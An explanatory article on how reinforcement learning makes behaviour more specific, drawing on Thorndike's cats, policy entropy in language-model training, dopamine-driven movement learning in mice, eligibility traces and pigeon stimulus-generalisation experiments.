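# How behaviour becomes more specific over reinforcement-learning training

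## What it means for behaviour to become more specific

Reinforcement learning is learning from reward. A learner acts, the result is good, bad or neutral, and the learner becomes more likely to repeat actions that turned out well. Psychologists have studied it in animals since the 1890s, and engineers use it to train robots, game-playing programs and language models. Behaviour learned this way tends to start out varied and become more specific with practice.

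For example, in the 1890s the American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in wooden crates with food outside. One crate opened when the cat clawed down a loop at the front. A cat new to the crate would squeeze at the gaps, bite the bars, push its paws out and claw at whatever it could reach until it happened to catch the loop. One cat took 160 seconds to get out the first time, then 30, 90 and 60. On the last three of its 24 trials it took 6, 6 and 7 seconds. As cats learned a box like this, they gradually stopped squeezing and biting but kept clawing. Their clawing also became more exact, which Thorndike counted as the same change at a finer level of detail, because clawing that missed the loop was another useless movement to drop.

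### The basic terms

A *policy* is the rule that gives a learner's probability of taking each action in each situation. The new cat's policy spreads probability over squeezing, biting and clawing, while the practised cat's policy puts nearly all of it on the loop. *Reward* is whatever scores the result, such as food for the cat or a number for a computer program. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task, such as a trial in the crate, a game of chess or an answer from a language model.

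Training is *on-policy* when the learner learns from rollouts that its current policy produced. Barto and Dietterich, in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, give the example of a program that learns to steer by copying a good human driver. The driver never lets the wheels leave the road, so the program has no examples of how to recover when they do, and its first serious mistake can end in a crash. A program that learns from its own driving encounters its own mistakes and can learn to avoid them. But its experience depends on its policy, so it gets no further evidence about an action once it stops trying it.

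Psychologists divide conditioning in animals into two kinds. In classical conditioning, a signal regularly comes before an event that matters to the animal, whatever the animal does, and the animal comes to respond to the signal. Ivan Pavlov's dogs salivated at the sound of a metronome that had often come just before food. In operant conditioning, the event depends on what the animal does, and the animal does more of what brings good results. Thorndike's cats are an example, since the door opened only when they clawed the loop.

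Reinforcement learning in machines takes its name and basic idea from operant conditioning. Barto and Dietterich caution that its connection with animal behaviour is much less direct than the shared name suggests, because engineers have mostly cared about what they can compute and have seldom tried to copy animals in detail.

### Three things "more specific" can mean

*Response specificity* is how far behaviour in one situation concentrates on a few exact actions. *Stimulus specificity* is how far an action is limited to the situations where it earned reward. People also call behaviour more specific when they mean it has become more accurate, or succeeds more often. In the cat's first crate, these are hard to tell apart because the cat makes fewer kinds of movement and gets out more reliably at the same time.

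Behaviour can narrow and still spread to places where it has never been rewarded. Thorndike found that when a cat that had clawed its way out of the loop box was put in a box with a turning button or a thumb latch, it clawed at things more than it had at the very start and squeezed at holes less.

Or take a pigeon that pecks a lit disc whenever the disc lights up, red or green, although only red brings grain. It does one thing, so its response specificity could hardly be higher, and it has no stimulus specificity at all as far as colour goes. If it later learns to peck at red and stand still at green, it still does exactly one thing per colour. All the change is in where the pecking happens. (Psychologists measure this with a generalisation gradient, the curve of response strength against a test stimulus's distance from the trained one.)

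Response specificity depends on what one counts as an action. Barto and Dietterich describe someone wandering about with a mobile phone in search of a signal. The action could be a step in some direction, which the person repeats if reception improves, or it could be making a call from a certain spot, which the person returns to another day. In one of his experiments with cats in boxes, Thorndike opened the door whenever the cat licked itself. Over the trials, the lick shrank to a quick turn of the head with a flick or two of the tongue. An observer who recorded only "lick" or "no lick" would have missed that change.

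A language model's behaviour can be narrow but inaccurate, or varied but accurate. For example, when asked for 15% of 80, one model might answer "15" almost every time. Another might always answer 12 but use different methods, sometimes multiplying 80 by 0.15, sometimes taking a tenth of 80 and adding half as much again, and sometimes working out three twentieths of 80. Having several methods can help on harder problems, since one may work where another fails. Researchers therefore often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

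### Entropy and the effective number of actions

For response specificity there is a standard number, the *entropy* of the policy. It measures how spread out the policy's choices are: zero when one action is certain, highest when all are equally likely. If p(a) is the probability of action a in some situation, then

H = −Σ p(a) ln p(a),

where the sum runs over all the actions and ln is the natural logarithm.

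Take a box with four levers and a learner that presses each with probability 0.25. Each lever contributes 0.25 × 1.386 to the sum, so H = 1.386. Now let practice shift the probabilities to 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. The favourite lever contributes 0.030 and each of the others 0.046, which gives H = 0.168. (More than four fifths of what remains comes from the three levers that the learner hardly ever presses.)

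Entropy is easier to interpret when converted into an *effective number of actions*, exp(H), which is the number of equally likely actions that would give the same entropy. The even policy has exp(1.386) = 4 effective actions. The peaked policy has exp(0.168) ≈ 1.18, close to the value of 1 for a policy that always takes the same action.

Neither number depends on reward. To see how much that leaves out, keep the two policies fixed and change which levers pay:

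| Levers that pay | Even policy (4 effective actions) | Peaked policy (1.18 effective actions) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the favourite | 25% of presses succeed | 97% |
| Only one of the others | 25% | 1% |
| All four | 100% | 100% |

The peaked policy can be nearly perfect or nearly useless at the same entropy. Entropy also doesn't measure stimulus specificity. The pigeon that pecks at both colours and the one that pecks only at red both have zero entropy at each colour.

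A language model's actions are *tokens*, the words and pieces of words that it writes one at a time. In *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) define policy entropy in the usual way for such models, as H over the possible next tokens at each position, averaged over positions and sampled answers. (RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, means training a language model on tasks whose final answers a program can check.) Even when the entropy per token is small, whole answers can still vary a lot. If every position in a 100-token answer has an entropy of 0.168, the entropies add up to 16.8, and exp(16.8) is roughly 20 million effective answers. Many of those will be rewordings of one another, so the figure does not count different ideas.

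The count is easier to interpret when actions are larger. *ENVS* (2026), a paper on agents that operate a computer through its graphical interface, sampled eight actions from each policy at each of 54 held-out states and computed the effective number of distinct actions as 2^H, where H is the entropy in bits. The paper's own agent, trained to imitate recorded actions, had more effective actions than the model it started from, while a comparison agent trained by reinforcement learning had fewer. Eight samples can show at most eight different actions, so this method understates the variety of a policy that spreads its choices over many actions.

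Entropy commonly falls during reinforcement learning. Policy-gradient algorithms raise the probability of actions whose reward was above average and lower that of the others, and *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) shows that many of them reduce entropy as they train. Reward often rises as entropy falls. *SWE-Master* (2026) describes a training run for an agent that fixes software, in which reward climbed from 0.35 while entropy fell steadily. As training went on, the agent took more turns per task, but its choices at each point grew more predictable.

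Entropy doesn't always fall during training, though. According to Hao and colleagues' analysis, rewarding an already likely token or penalising an unlikely one lowers entropy, while rewarding an unlikely token or penalising a likely one tends to raise it. Whether entropy rises or falls overall depends on which updates dominate. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) documents agents whose entropy rose again partway through training. The flatter policies produced more degenerate, low-quality attempts, so the rise did not restore useful variety. *ENVS* states that on-policy policy-gradient training cannot raise entropy without an explicit bonus for doing so, which looks too strong given the two results above.

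*What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on training language models by reinforcement, calls entropy the most useful single diagnostic and advises keeping it in a middle range, where a few likely tokens carry most of the probability but others remain possible. Entropy seems a reasonable check on whether a learner is still trying things, but it doesn't show whether the learner has settled on the right thing, as the lever table makes clear. There is some evidence that preserving alternatives helps. The models that Petrenko and colleagues trained with entropy-preserving methods ended up performing better and remained easier to train further in new environments.

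### Exploration and credit assignment

The behaviour a policy narrows onto depends on exploration and credit assignment. *Exploration* means trying actions other than the one that currently looks best, to find out what they do. It determines which actions get tested. *Credit assignment* means working out which earlier actions or cues a reward should strengthen, and so it determines which of the tested actions become more likely.

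Both problems exist because a reward is a score, which contains much less information than a correct answer. In *supervised learning*, the other main way to train a machine, each example comes with a label that gives the correct output. In the four-lever box, one label ("press the third") is enough to identify the paying lever, even for a learner that has never touched it. A reward of zero after pressing the first lever rules out only that lever and leaves three. Even if the learner knew that exactly one lever pays and that it pays every time, and never repeated a failure, it would need 2.5 presses on average to find that lever.

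Barto and Dietterich use the wandering phone user to make the same point. Each signal reading shows how good the current spot is, but not where the best spot is or even which way to walk next. They add that being the best is a relative property. Someone looking up a name in a telephone directory can stop on finding it, because they recognise it on sight, but a phone user comparing two spots has to try both to learn which is better.

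The phone user also remembers which spot worked, and next time goes straight there without searching. Successful learning narrows behaviour in this way, and the narrowing does harm only when it happens before the search has found the good spot.

Bad luck alone can make a learner's behaviour narrow too early. Suppose one lever gives a reward of 1 on 60% of presses and another does so on 80%. A learner presses each once, and from then on always chooses the lever with the better average so far. The probability that the worse lever gives a reward on its first press and the better one doesn't is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The better lever's average is then zero and the worse lever's average will always stay above zero, so the learner keeps pressing the worse lever. This leaves 12% of such learners with the wrong lever and an entropy of zero. Other unlucky starts trap some more, because if both levers fail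 at first, the worse one may still be the first to give a reward. A trapped learner's *regret*, the gap between the best achievable average reward and the average reward its policy gets, is 0.2 per press. The learner can't detect this, because measuring regret requires knowing the better lever's average reward.

Credit assignment becomes difficult when several actions come before one reward. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the problem as learning, from a finite amount of experience, how much an action influences an outcome. A chess program makes a long series of moves and receives no reward until the game ends, and even a won game can include blunders. Language models face a similar difficulty. The common training method that Hao and colleagues analyse typically gives every token in an answer the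 same credit, whether it belongs to the decisive step or to a passing remark.

Suppose the cat turns to its left, claws the loop that opens the door, and gets out to the food. Both movements came just before the food, so both should become more likely, which is one reason early learning can be so broad. Later trials can separate the two movements if the cat turns without clawing and the door stays shut, or claws without turning and the door opens. But the cat has to produce those trials itself. If turning becomes so habitual that the cat never claws without it, every reward for clawing also rewards turning, and the cat keeps making the useless movement.

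## Mice rewarded for a single movement

To see which movements get credit by mistake, a researcher needs to record everything an animal does, including unrewarded movements. Tang, Paixao and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic behaviour restructuring mediates dopamine-dependent credit assignment*, did this with mice. They let each mouse wander around an empty box and triggered a burst of dopamine in its brain whenever it made one particular movement. Dopamine is a chemical that some brain cells use to signal to others, and animals tend to repeat what they were doing just before a burst of it. At first the mice made the chosen movement and several similar ones more often. Over three days, the chosen movement came to dominate.

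### A reward with no lever and no food

In most operant experiments, the animal operates a device. For example, Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013), in *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, trained mice to press one of two levers for a burst of dopamine. A mouse had to walk to the lever before pressing it, and lever counts don't reveal whether it also reared or turned more often. Food rewards complicate this further because the animal has to go and eat them.

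Tang and colleagues rewarded movements that mice already make spontaneously, wherever in the box they made them, so a movement could not become more common just because it brought the mouse closer to a lever or a food tray. The researchers could also track the frequency of every kind of movement at the same time, and see which others became more or less common when one was rewarded.

Each mouse wore a wireless motion sensor, weighing about 1.8 grams, on its head. The sensor took 200 readings a second. The mouse first spent 75 minutes exploring a box about 40 centimetres across, without rewards. Software then cut the readings into pieces 300 milliseconds long, described each piece by its posture, vertical acceleration, turning and overall movement, and grouped similar pieces into clusters. This gave about 34 clusters per mouse in the group that would later get dopamine and about 36 in the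 control group. Tang and colleagues treated each cluster as one action.

The researchers used the *earth mover's distance* to measure how similar two movements were. It treats two sets of readings as heaps of soil, and measures how much soil one would have to move, and how far, to turn one heap into the other.

For each mouse, the researchers chose a vigorous target movement that the system could identify reliably and that the mouse didn't tend to repeat in quick succession. One mouse might receive dopamine for turning one way with its head up, and another for turning the other way with its head down.

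In 15 mice, the dopamine cells of the ventral tegmental area, in the midbrain, carried a protein that makes cells fire in blue light. When the incoming readings matched the target movement better than any other, a computer switched on a laser after 35 to 55 milliseconds, and an optical fibre carried its light to those cells for 600 milliseconds. Ten control mice had the same fibre and laser but lacked the protein.

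In a few mice, the researchers also checked that the laser released dopamine much as a drop of sugar water does in a hungry mouse. The dopamine bursts from the laser and the sugar water were similar in size and faded similarly. Both appeared in the upper and lower parts of the striatum, a region deep in the brain that helps to select actions, although the laser had a relatively stronger effect in the upper part.

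On the first day of training, each mouse spent 30 minutes in the box without the laser and 60 minutes with it. The second and third days had 60 minutes each. (The article originally gave 90 minutes for those two days, an error that Tang, Paixao and colleagues (2024), in *Author Correction*, put right.)

### Similar movements rise first

After 10 to 15 stimulations, the stimulated mice were making the target movement significantly more often and at shorter intervals, and their overall behaviour had become more similar to it. This change came very early in training, since Tang and colleagues counted 97,924 laser triggers across the 15 mice, or about 6,500 each.

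During the first session, the movements most similar to the target also became more common, although they did not trigger the laser. The least similar movements became rarer. Every 300-millisecond piece gets exactly one label, so when some movements become more common, others must become rarer, but this does not explain why the least similar ones did.

By the third day the target was the most common movement, and the frequency of the others dropped steeply with their distance from the target. This curve looks like a generalisation gradient with movements in place of stimuli, and it got steeper with training. The control mice showed no such pattern.

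Tang and colleagues then sorted every movement by how its frequency changed over the three days. Three types of trajectory covered 94% of them:

| Trajectory | What happened to the movement | Where it was most common |
|---|---|---|
| Sustained increase | Rose early and stayed up | Movements most similar to the target |
| Transient increase | Rose early, then fell significantly by day three | Moderately similar movements, alongside sustained increases |
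| Decrease | Fell early and stayed down | Movements very unlike the target |

The narrowing was therefore incomplete. Most of the movements closest to the target were still more common on day three than before training, although the target had become much more common than they were. The movements that became more common and then declined were mainly those less similar to the target. These temporary increases are the clearest sign of credit being given too widely and later withdrawn, and they can occur even in a ten-action policy small enough to calculate by hand.

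A simpler explanation is that the wrong movement sometimes triggered the laser. If this happened early on, similar movements would have earned dopamine directly, without credit spreading to them. Tang and colleagues found only one mismatch in the 97,924 triggers, but that figure alone doesn't rule this out, since the borders between neighbouring clusters are somewhat arbitrary. When choosing targets, the researchers had accepted movements with a false-positive rate of up to 5.5%, judged against the original clustering. Their second check is more convincing. They mapped individual instances of each movement by similarity, and the movements with transient increases overlapped little or not at all with the target.

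Further tests showed that the mice were responding to the link between movement and dopamine. When Tang and colleagues switched off the laser for an hour, the mice made the target movement less often, though still in bursts, and it recovered rapidly once the laser was back on. The researchers then chose a very different target for 13 of the 15 mice. The old target returned to its baseline frequency while the new one became more frequent. As before, similar movements also increased at first, but the increase became more and more limited to the target. Finally, the researchers gave stimulation at the same average rate but at random moments, and the new target became less frequent until they paired it with stimulation again. If dopamine had simply made the mice more active, random stimulation should have worked equally well.

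### What the mouse did just before

A useless movement can also be reinforced because it comes just before the reward, like the cat's turn to the left. Tang and colleagues measured how long before the target movement each other movement typically occurred during the baseline period. This timing and the movement's similarity to the target together predicted how its frequency changed over training better than either did alone.

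Similarity and timing are hard to separate, though. Their correlation was 0.61, perhaps because a mouse passes through similar postures on its way into a movement. Timing mainly helped to predict which movements would decline. For movements that rose, permanently or temporarily, similarity alone predicted the trajectory just as well.

Pairs of successive movements provide better evidence. A single movement tended to occur about as often shortly after the target as shortly before it, so a rise in its frequency can't show whether stimulation reinforced the movements before the target or those after it. Pairs are more distinctive. For example, a mouse might often go from rearing to turning left just before the target but seldom just after it. Tang and colleagues identified pairs that were typical of a particular 1.2-second window around the target at baseline, and tracked their frequency through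 training. Pairs typical of the 1.2 seconds before stimulation or of the stimulation period itself became more common early on, but pairs typical of the time after stimulation did not.

### Eligibility traces

For dopamine to strengthen a movement that is already over, the brain must keep some record of it. The usual explanation is an *eligibility trace*, a fading record of recent actions that decides how much credit each gets when a reward arrives. Suppose an action sets its trace to 1, and the trace then halves every h seconds. After t seconds the trace is

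e(t) = (1/2)^(t/h).

If a reward signal M then arrives, the strength w of the tendency to take that action changes by

Δw = α M e(t),

where α is a small number that sets the speed of learning.

A mouse rears, turns left two seconds later, and makes the target movement one second after that, which triggers dopamine immediately. If h = 1 second, the trace of rearing halves three times before the dopamine arrives, so rearing gets one eighth of the full credit. The left turn gets half, and the target movement gets full credit.

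Repetition widens the gap in credit between the target movement and movements that precede a burst by coincidence. The target comes immediately before every burst, so it gets full credit each time. Rearing three seconds before the first burst gets one eighth as much credit, but if the mouse rears at that point before only one burst in five, rearing's average credit is one fortieth of the target's.

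But this rule can't produce a transient increase by itself, because it never lowers w as long as M is positive. The useless movements may become rarer again because the target movement takes up more of the mouse's time, or because M is sometimes negative.

*Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales* (Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues, 2018) reviews how brain cells could implement such a trace. When two connected cells are active together, the connection between them, called a synapse, enters a temporary state that doesn't itself change the synapse's strength. This state is the trace. The strength changes only if a further signal, such as a burst of dopamine, arrives before the trace has faded. Dopamine reaches a great many synapses at once but changes only those that hold a trace, so such a widespread signal can still strengthen particular actions. In the review's equations,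 the trace decays exponentially with a time constant τ, so it halves every 0.69τ seconds.

According to *Neuromodulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity, and Theory of Three-Factor Learning Rules*, engineers also use a decaying trace in some policy-gradient methods, following the rule of thumb that recent choices deserve more credit for a reward than distant ones.

The trace seems to be short in the striatum. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* describes an experiment in which dopamine enlarged the tiny spines that receive a cell's inputs only if it arrived roughly 0.3 to 2 seconds after the input. Dopamine that arrived sooner had no effect, so a trace that starts at full strength and halves steadily is a simplification.

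In *A behavioural correlate of the synaptic eligibility trace in the nucleus accumbens*, Yamaguchi, Maeda and colleagues (2022) looked for a similar limit in behaviour. They held mice still by the head, played a half-second tone, and delivered water straight to the mouth at a set delay. The mice learned to lick at the tone if the water came within one second after the tone began. They showed no significant learning when the delay was two seconds, or when the water came before the tone. Only seven mice had the two-second delay, so the experiment could have missed a weak effect. But the researchers found the same limit when they replaced the tone with stimulation of nerve fibres running into the nucleus accumbens, the part of the striatum that this kind of learning depended on.

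That was classical rather than operant conditioning, but the limit fits the roughly one-second window that Tang and colleagues found for movements. Yamaguchi and colleagues note that other researchers have found longer traces, of about 5 seconds in the neocortex and 10 minutes in the hippocampus.

### Learning two movements in order

A trace that lasts only a second or two does not obviously explain how an animal could learn about something it did ten seconds earlier. Tang and colleagues studied this with another 15 stimulated mice with no previous training. The laser now fired only when a mouse made one target movement, T1, and later another, T2. The mouse could take any amount of time and do anything else between them. For each mouse, the researchers chose two movements that it already tended to make 2 to 10 seconds apart.

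Fourteen of the 15 mice reached the criterion of 3.2 rewarded sequences a minute above baseline. In the remaining mouse, the typical gap between movements T1 and T2 was still very long after ten sessions. When Tang and colleagues rewarded that mouse for each movement separately, it learned both and then learned the sequence.

Mice learned fastest if their two movements, T1 and T2, had started out close together in time. A typical starting gap of about 4.7 seconds separated the seven fast learners from the seven slow ones. Neither the similarity between T1 and T2 nor the frequency of the sequence before training explained the difference, which remained when the researchers compared mice after equal numbers of rewards. Slow learners often improved suddenly in the sessions when their typical gap fell below 2 to 4 seconds.

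An eligibility trace would explain why the gap between T1 and the dopamine matters so much. If the trace halves every second, a T1 that comes 8 seconds before the dopamine gets 1/256 of the full credit, while one that comes 2 seconds before gets 1/4, which is 64 times as much.

To see when behaviour narrowed onto each target movement, Tang and colleagues divided the frequency of a typical lookalike by the frequency of the target. If a mouse makes T2 ten times a minute and the typical lookalike eight times, this index is 0.8, which means little narrowing. If the lookalike drops to twice a minute, the index is 0.2. By the end of training, the index had fallen for both T1 and T2.

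In slow learners, behaviour narrowed onto T2 first. By the session where T2 was furthest ahead, which Tang and colleagues call the turning point, the mice were also making T1 within a few seconds of T2 more often, but they didn't yet favour T1 over similar movements. Their behaviour narrowed onto T1 only afterwards. Fast learners showed no consistent order.

Some of this pattern comes from how the researchers chose the sessions to compare. Where possible, they started from a session in which T1 was level with T2 or ahead of it, and they ended the first phase at the session where T2 led by most, so T2 was bound to gain on T1 in between. Another result, which doesn't depend on that choice, is that T2's lead over the whole course of learning was greater when the original gap between T1 and T2 was longer. That gap accounted for about two thirds of the variation in this lead between mice, while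 the time from T2 to the next T1 accounted for almost none.

The gap from T1 to T2 may shrink before the mouse has singled out T1 simply because the mouse makes T2 more often, which brings the next T2 sooner after any given T1. Dopamine then arrives while more of T1's trace is left, so credit can reach an early step even if the trace never gets longer. This explanation would also fit the finding that the time from T2 to the next T1 had not shrunk significantly by the turning point.

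### Dopamine as a prediction error

Dopamine cells also respond to how a reward compares with what the animal expected. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) describes recordings from monkeys that learned to touch a lever for fruit juice when a small light came on. Early in training, most dopamine cells fired a short burst after the juice. After several days, they fired at the light and no longer responded to the juice. If the juice did not come, their firing dropped below its normal rate at the time the juice was due.

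Schultz and colleagues interpret this as a *reward-prediction error*, the difference between what happens and what the animal predicted. In their model it is

δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t+1) − V(t),

where r(t) is the reward at time t, V(t) is the prediction of reward from that moment on, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Let the juice be worth 1 and, for simplicity, set γ to 1. Before training, the monkey predicts nothing, so V is 0 throughout and the juice gives δ = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. After training, the light raises the prediction from 0 to 1, which gives δ = 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 at the light. When the juice comes, there is nothing further to predict, so δ = 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the juice doesn't come, δ = 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. The same formula helps explain why animals learn little about a new cue when another cue already predicts the reward.

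The prediction error and the eligibility trace combine in one rule, with δ replacing M. The trace determines which actions a burst of dopamine changes, and the error determines how much and in which direction they change.

Tang and colleagues' laser delivered the same pulses on the thousandth success as on the first, so the artificial part of the signal, unlike a natural prediction error, could not fade as the mice came to expect it. In mice the natural signal may not fade completely either. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* (Bech, Crochet and colleagues, 2023) notes that dopamine cells in mice typically still respond somewhat to a fully predicted reward, whereas in monkeys the response disappears.

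Tang and colleagues suggest that similar movements use overlapping groups of cells in the striatum, so dopamine after one movement strengthens the others too. That explains why similar movements increase at first better than it explains why they later decline. Natural dips in dopamine could explain why the increase is transient. Early in training, the mouse doesn't expect dopamine, so a near miss causes no dip and is strengthened because it resembles the target. Later, the mouse may expect dopamine when it makes a similar movement, and when none comes, a dip would weaken that movement. This is only a guess, since Tang and colleagues leave the mechanism of refinement to future studies.

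Credit could also move backwards through a sequence by way of prediction errors. Once T2 reliably predicts dopamine, T1 should produce a positive error because it makes a rewarded T2 more likely. T1 could then gain credit even if its own trace had faded by the time the laser fired. Distinguishing this from the effect of a shrinking gap would require recording the animals' own dopamine while they learned the sequence.

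The mice were rewarded for one movement and got nothing for coming close, but similar movements still became more common. The Allen Institute's press release on the experiment compared the process to a game of "warm, warmer, hot", which could mislead because a player in that game is told about every step closer. Young zebra finches get feedback more like the game's. Columbia's Zuckerman Institute reports that dopamine rose when a young bird's practice song was more like its adult version and fell when it was less so.

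A burst of dopamine may reinforce a movement without feeling good. Rossi and colleagues let four mice prolong the stimulation by holding down the lever. If the mice had enjoyed it from moment to moment, they should have learned to hold the lever longer, but their presses got shorter. Rossi and colleagues could not rule out that the pleasure came later, or that the mice liked the sudden drop when stimulation ended.

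### How far the result extends

Tang and colleagues caution that a mouse in an empty box has a narrower range of behaviour than one in a more natural setting. They add that their stimulation was similar but not identical to the effect of sugar water, and that the frequency, duration and location of the stimulation could affect how quickly behaviour narrows and how far back in time credit is assigned. They still expect the general pattern to hold.

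Other experiments support the finding that dopamine alone can shape spontaneous behaviour. In *Spontaneous behaviour is structured by reinforcement without explicit reward* (2023), Markowitz and colleagues stimulated dopamine fibres in part of the upper striatum after particular short movements. According to *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine* (2025), those movements became more common and stayed so after the stimulation stopped. In Tang and colleagues' mice, the target movement became less common once the laser was turned off, so how long the effect lasts may depend on the method.

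In *Dopamine builds and reveals reward-associated latent behavioral attractors* (2024), mice earned dopamine for reaching any of three unmarked places in an open arena, but never for the same place twice in a row. With practice, they travelled shorter distances between rewarded places. In *Sensory Cues Potentiate VTA Dopamine Mediated Reinforcement* (2024), rats worked for brief bursts of dopamine without a cue, but they learned faster and responded more vigorously when a cue came with each burst. Tang and colleagues' mice had no such cue, so animals in surroundings with more sensory cues might learn faster.

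Whether a burst of dopamine can stand in for an ordinary reward is less clear. *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference* (2024) tested mice on a two-step choice task. Mice would poke their noses into a port to get more dopamine stimulation, but within the task the stimulation did not reproduce the effect of real rewards on their choices. The paper's explanation is that the mice were using rewards as evidence about the current state of the task. A mouse doing this can change its behaviour after a reward even if dopamine has not strengthened the action it just took.

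Dopamine may also affect learning differently in different parts of the striatum. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (2025), researchers stimulated dopamine release in the tail of the striatum while mice were choosing a side based on sensory evidence. Over a session, the mice came to favour the side opposite the stimulated half of the brain. Stimulating the lower striatum at the same point in the task had no significant effect. When the mice could choose freely, without sensory evidence, stimulating the lower striatum drew them towards the port paired with stimulation, but stimulating the tail did not. Tang and colleagues' laser released dopamine in both the upper and lower striatum, so their experiment cannot show which region made the similar movements more frequent or which made them less frequent.

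## Pigeons that learn which signal matters

Credit for a reward can spread to too many signals, as well as to too many movements. In one of Pavlov's experiments, food followed a luminous circle but never a luminous square. *SSCC TD* (2014), a paper on computer models of conditioning, recounts that the dog salivated at both shapes at first and at the circle alone only after enough training, which is an increase in stimulus specificity.

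The dog got food after the circle and none after the square, and either experience could have produced this change. Psychologists disagreed for decades about whether repeated food after the circle was enough by itself, or whether the dog also needed the squares to learn that shape mattered. From the 1950s onwards, they tested this mostly on pigeons.

### Pecking at colours near the trained one

In 1956, Norman Guttman and Harry Kalish trained hungry pigeons to peck a small lit disc, called a key, for grain. During training, each bird saw only one colour on the key, with a wavelength of 530, 550, 580 or 600 nanometres (green to orange). Grain came at irregular intervals averaging one minute, which is called a *variable-interval schedule*. A bird on this schedule is used to pecking many times without reward, so it keeps pecking long after the grain stops. The researchers could therefore show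 it a series of other colours, without any grain, and count its pecks at each one.

The birds pecked most at the trained colour. *Experiments in Discrimination* (Guttman, 1958) describes their pecking rate at other colours as falling in proportion to the difference in wavelength. According to Shepard (1987), researchers had no method that gave reliable generalisation gradients until the mid-twentieth century, although Pavlov had noticed about fifty years earlier that his dogs salivated at sounds similar to the one that came before food.

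Guttman and Kalish found that gradients were no narrower in the parts of the spectrum where pigeons see small differences well. They should have been narrower there if the birds pecked at nearby colours simply because they couldn't tell them apart.

### Two explanations of the gradient

Clark Hull and Kenneth Spence held that reward itself produces a gradient. Each reward strengthens the response to whatever stimulus is present, and some of that strength spreads automatically to similar stimuli, less to those that differ more. Withholding reward builds inhibition, which spreads in the same way. On this view, unrewarded experience changes the shape of a gradient but isn't needed to produce one.

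Karl Lashley and Marjorie Wade argued in 1946 that an animal has to learn that colour matters before colour can control its behaviour, and that it learns this by experiencing different consequences for different colours. An animal without this experience should respond equally to all colours, giving a flat gradient.

Guttman and Kalish's birds had seen only one colour on the key, so their sloping gradients seem to favour Hull and Spence. But the birds may have had some discrimination training by accident. Budnik (1974), in *The Effect of the Amount of Training on the Development of Generalization*, describes a suggestion that pigeons sometimes peck the wall beside the lit key, which never brings grain. They could then learn that grain comes only from pecking the lit colour.

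The textbook chapter *Attention & Categorization* points out that an animal may also learn during testing that the new stimuli don't bring the usual outcome. This probably had a limited effect on Guttman and Kalish's gradients, since the trained colour brought no grain during their test either.

A pigeon has also seen many colours before it reaches the laboratory. To rule out such experience, researchers raised ducklings under sodium light, which has a single wavelength of 589 nanometres. The ducklings then learned to respond to that light and not to a second light of either 570 or 610 nanometres. In later tests, those trained against 570 responded most at 600, and those trained against 610 responded most at 580. Ducklings raised in white light did the same. The ducklings raised under sodium light could therefore place colours in order without having grown up seeing them, which goes against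 a strong reading of Lashley and Wade. But all the ducklings had discrimination training before the test, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have responded after training with reward alone.

### Tones with and without silence

A tone allows a cleaner test because it can be heard throughout the box. It sounds the same whether a pigeon pecks the key or the wall, so the bird can't learn from stray pecks that the tone matters.

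In 1960, H. M. Jenkins and R. H. Harrison rewarded some pigeons for pecking a lit key while a 1,000 Hz tone played throughout. They gave other pigeons discrimination training, in which pecks earned grain while the tone was on but not in silence. Neither group had heard any other tone before the researchers tested them with tones from 300 to 3,500 Hz. Birds that had always heard the tone during training pecked at about the same rate at every pitch. Birds also trained with silence pecked most around 1,000 Hz and much less at distant pitches.

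Loudness could account for some of the slope. Budnik notes that pigeons hear faint sounds best at about 1,000 Hz, so a tone at another pitch may seem quieter to them. But that was equally true of both groups, so it doesn't explain why only one had a steep gradient.

Jenkins and Harrison reversed the arrangement in 1962, making the tone the signal for no grain. The birds then pecked least when they heard that tone and more when they heard tones further from it. An unrewarded stimulus can therefore have its own upside-down gradient, as Hull and Spence had supposed. Budnik explains that when the rewarded and unrewarded stimuli are of different kinds, such as a tone and a noise, researchers can measure the gradient around one without the other distorting it.

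*Discrimination training affects stimulus generalization in mice during Pavlovian eyeblink conditioning* (2024) also found that unrewarded trials sharpen a gradient. Mice learned to blink at a tone. When training included a lower tone that never had the usual consequence, they blinked less often and less fully at tones below the trained one.

A later experiment complicates Lashley and Wade's view, which the flat gradients of 1960 fit well. Rudolph and Van Houten (1977), in *Auditory stimulus control in pigeons*, trained one group of birds with a 1,000 Hz tone and a lit key, and another with the same tone in total darkness. The gradients were rather shallow with the key lit and steeper in the dark. Both groups were on the same variable-interval schedule, so removing the light caused the difference. This suggests that the tone and the key light had been competing for control of the pecking.

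The way a bird earns its reward also affects how closely its pecking depends on the signal. Hearst, Koresko and Poppen (1964), in *Stimulus generalization and the response-reinforcement contingency*, compared the usual variable-interval schedule with one that rewarded pigeons for pecking slowly. The second schedule produced much flatter gradients across lines of different tilt. A bird that must wait between pecks may rely on its sense of time or its movements while waiting, and less on the line.

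### More days of the same reward

If reward alone sharpens control by a stimulus, the gradient should keep getting steeper with training, even if the animal encounters no other stimulus. Eliot Hearst and Minnie Koresko tested this in 1968 by giving separate groups of pigeons different amounts of training on a variable-interval schedule. Budnik reports that the gradient was shallow after two days of training and became progressively steeper up to fourteen. Hearst later extended the training to 64 days, but the gradients differed little from those after 8 and 16 days.

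Budnik's figures refer to *absolute* gradients, which plot the number of pecks at each stimulus. *Relative* gradients plot each stimulus's share of all the pecks. Suppose a bird makes 100 pecks at the trained stimulus and 60 at a neighbouring one, and after more training makes 300 and 180. The difference has grown from 40 to 120, so the absolute gradient is steeper, but the bird is no more selective, because it still pecks at the neighbour 60% as often as at the trained stimulus. Hearst and Koresko argued that confusion between these two measures caused much of the disagreement among earlier experiments about whether gradients steepened or flattened with training.

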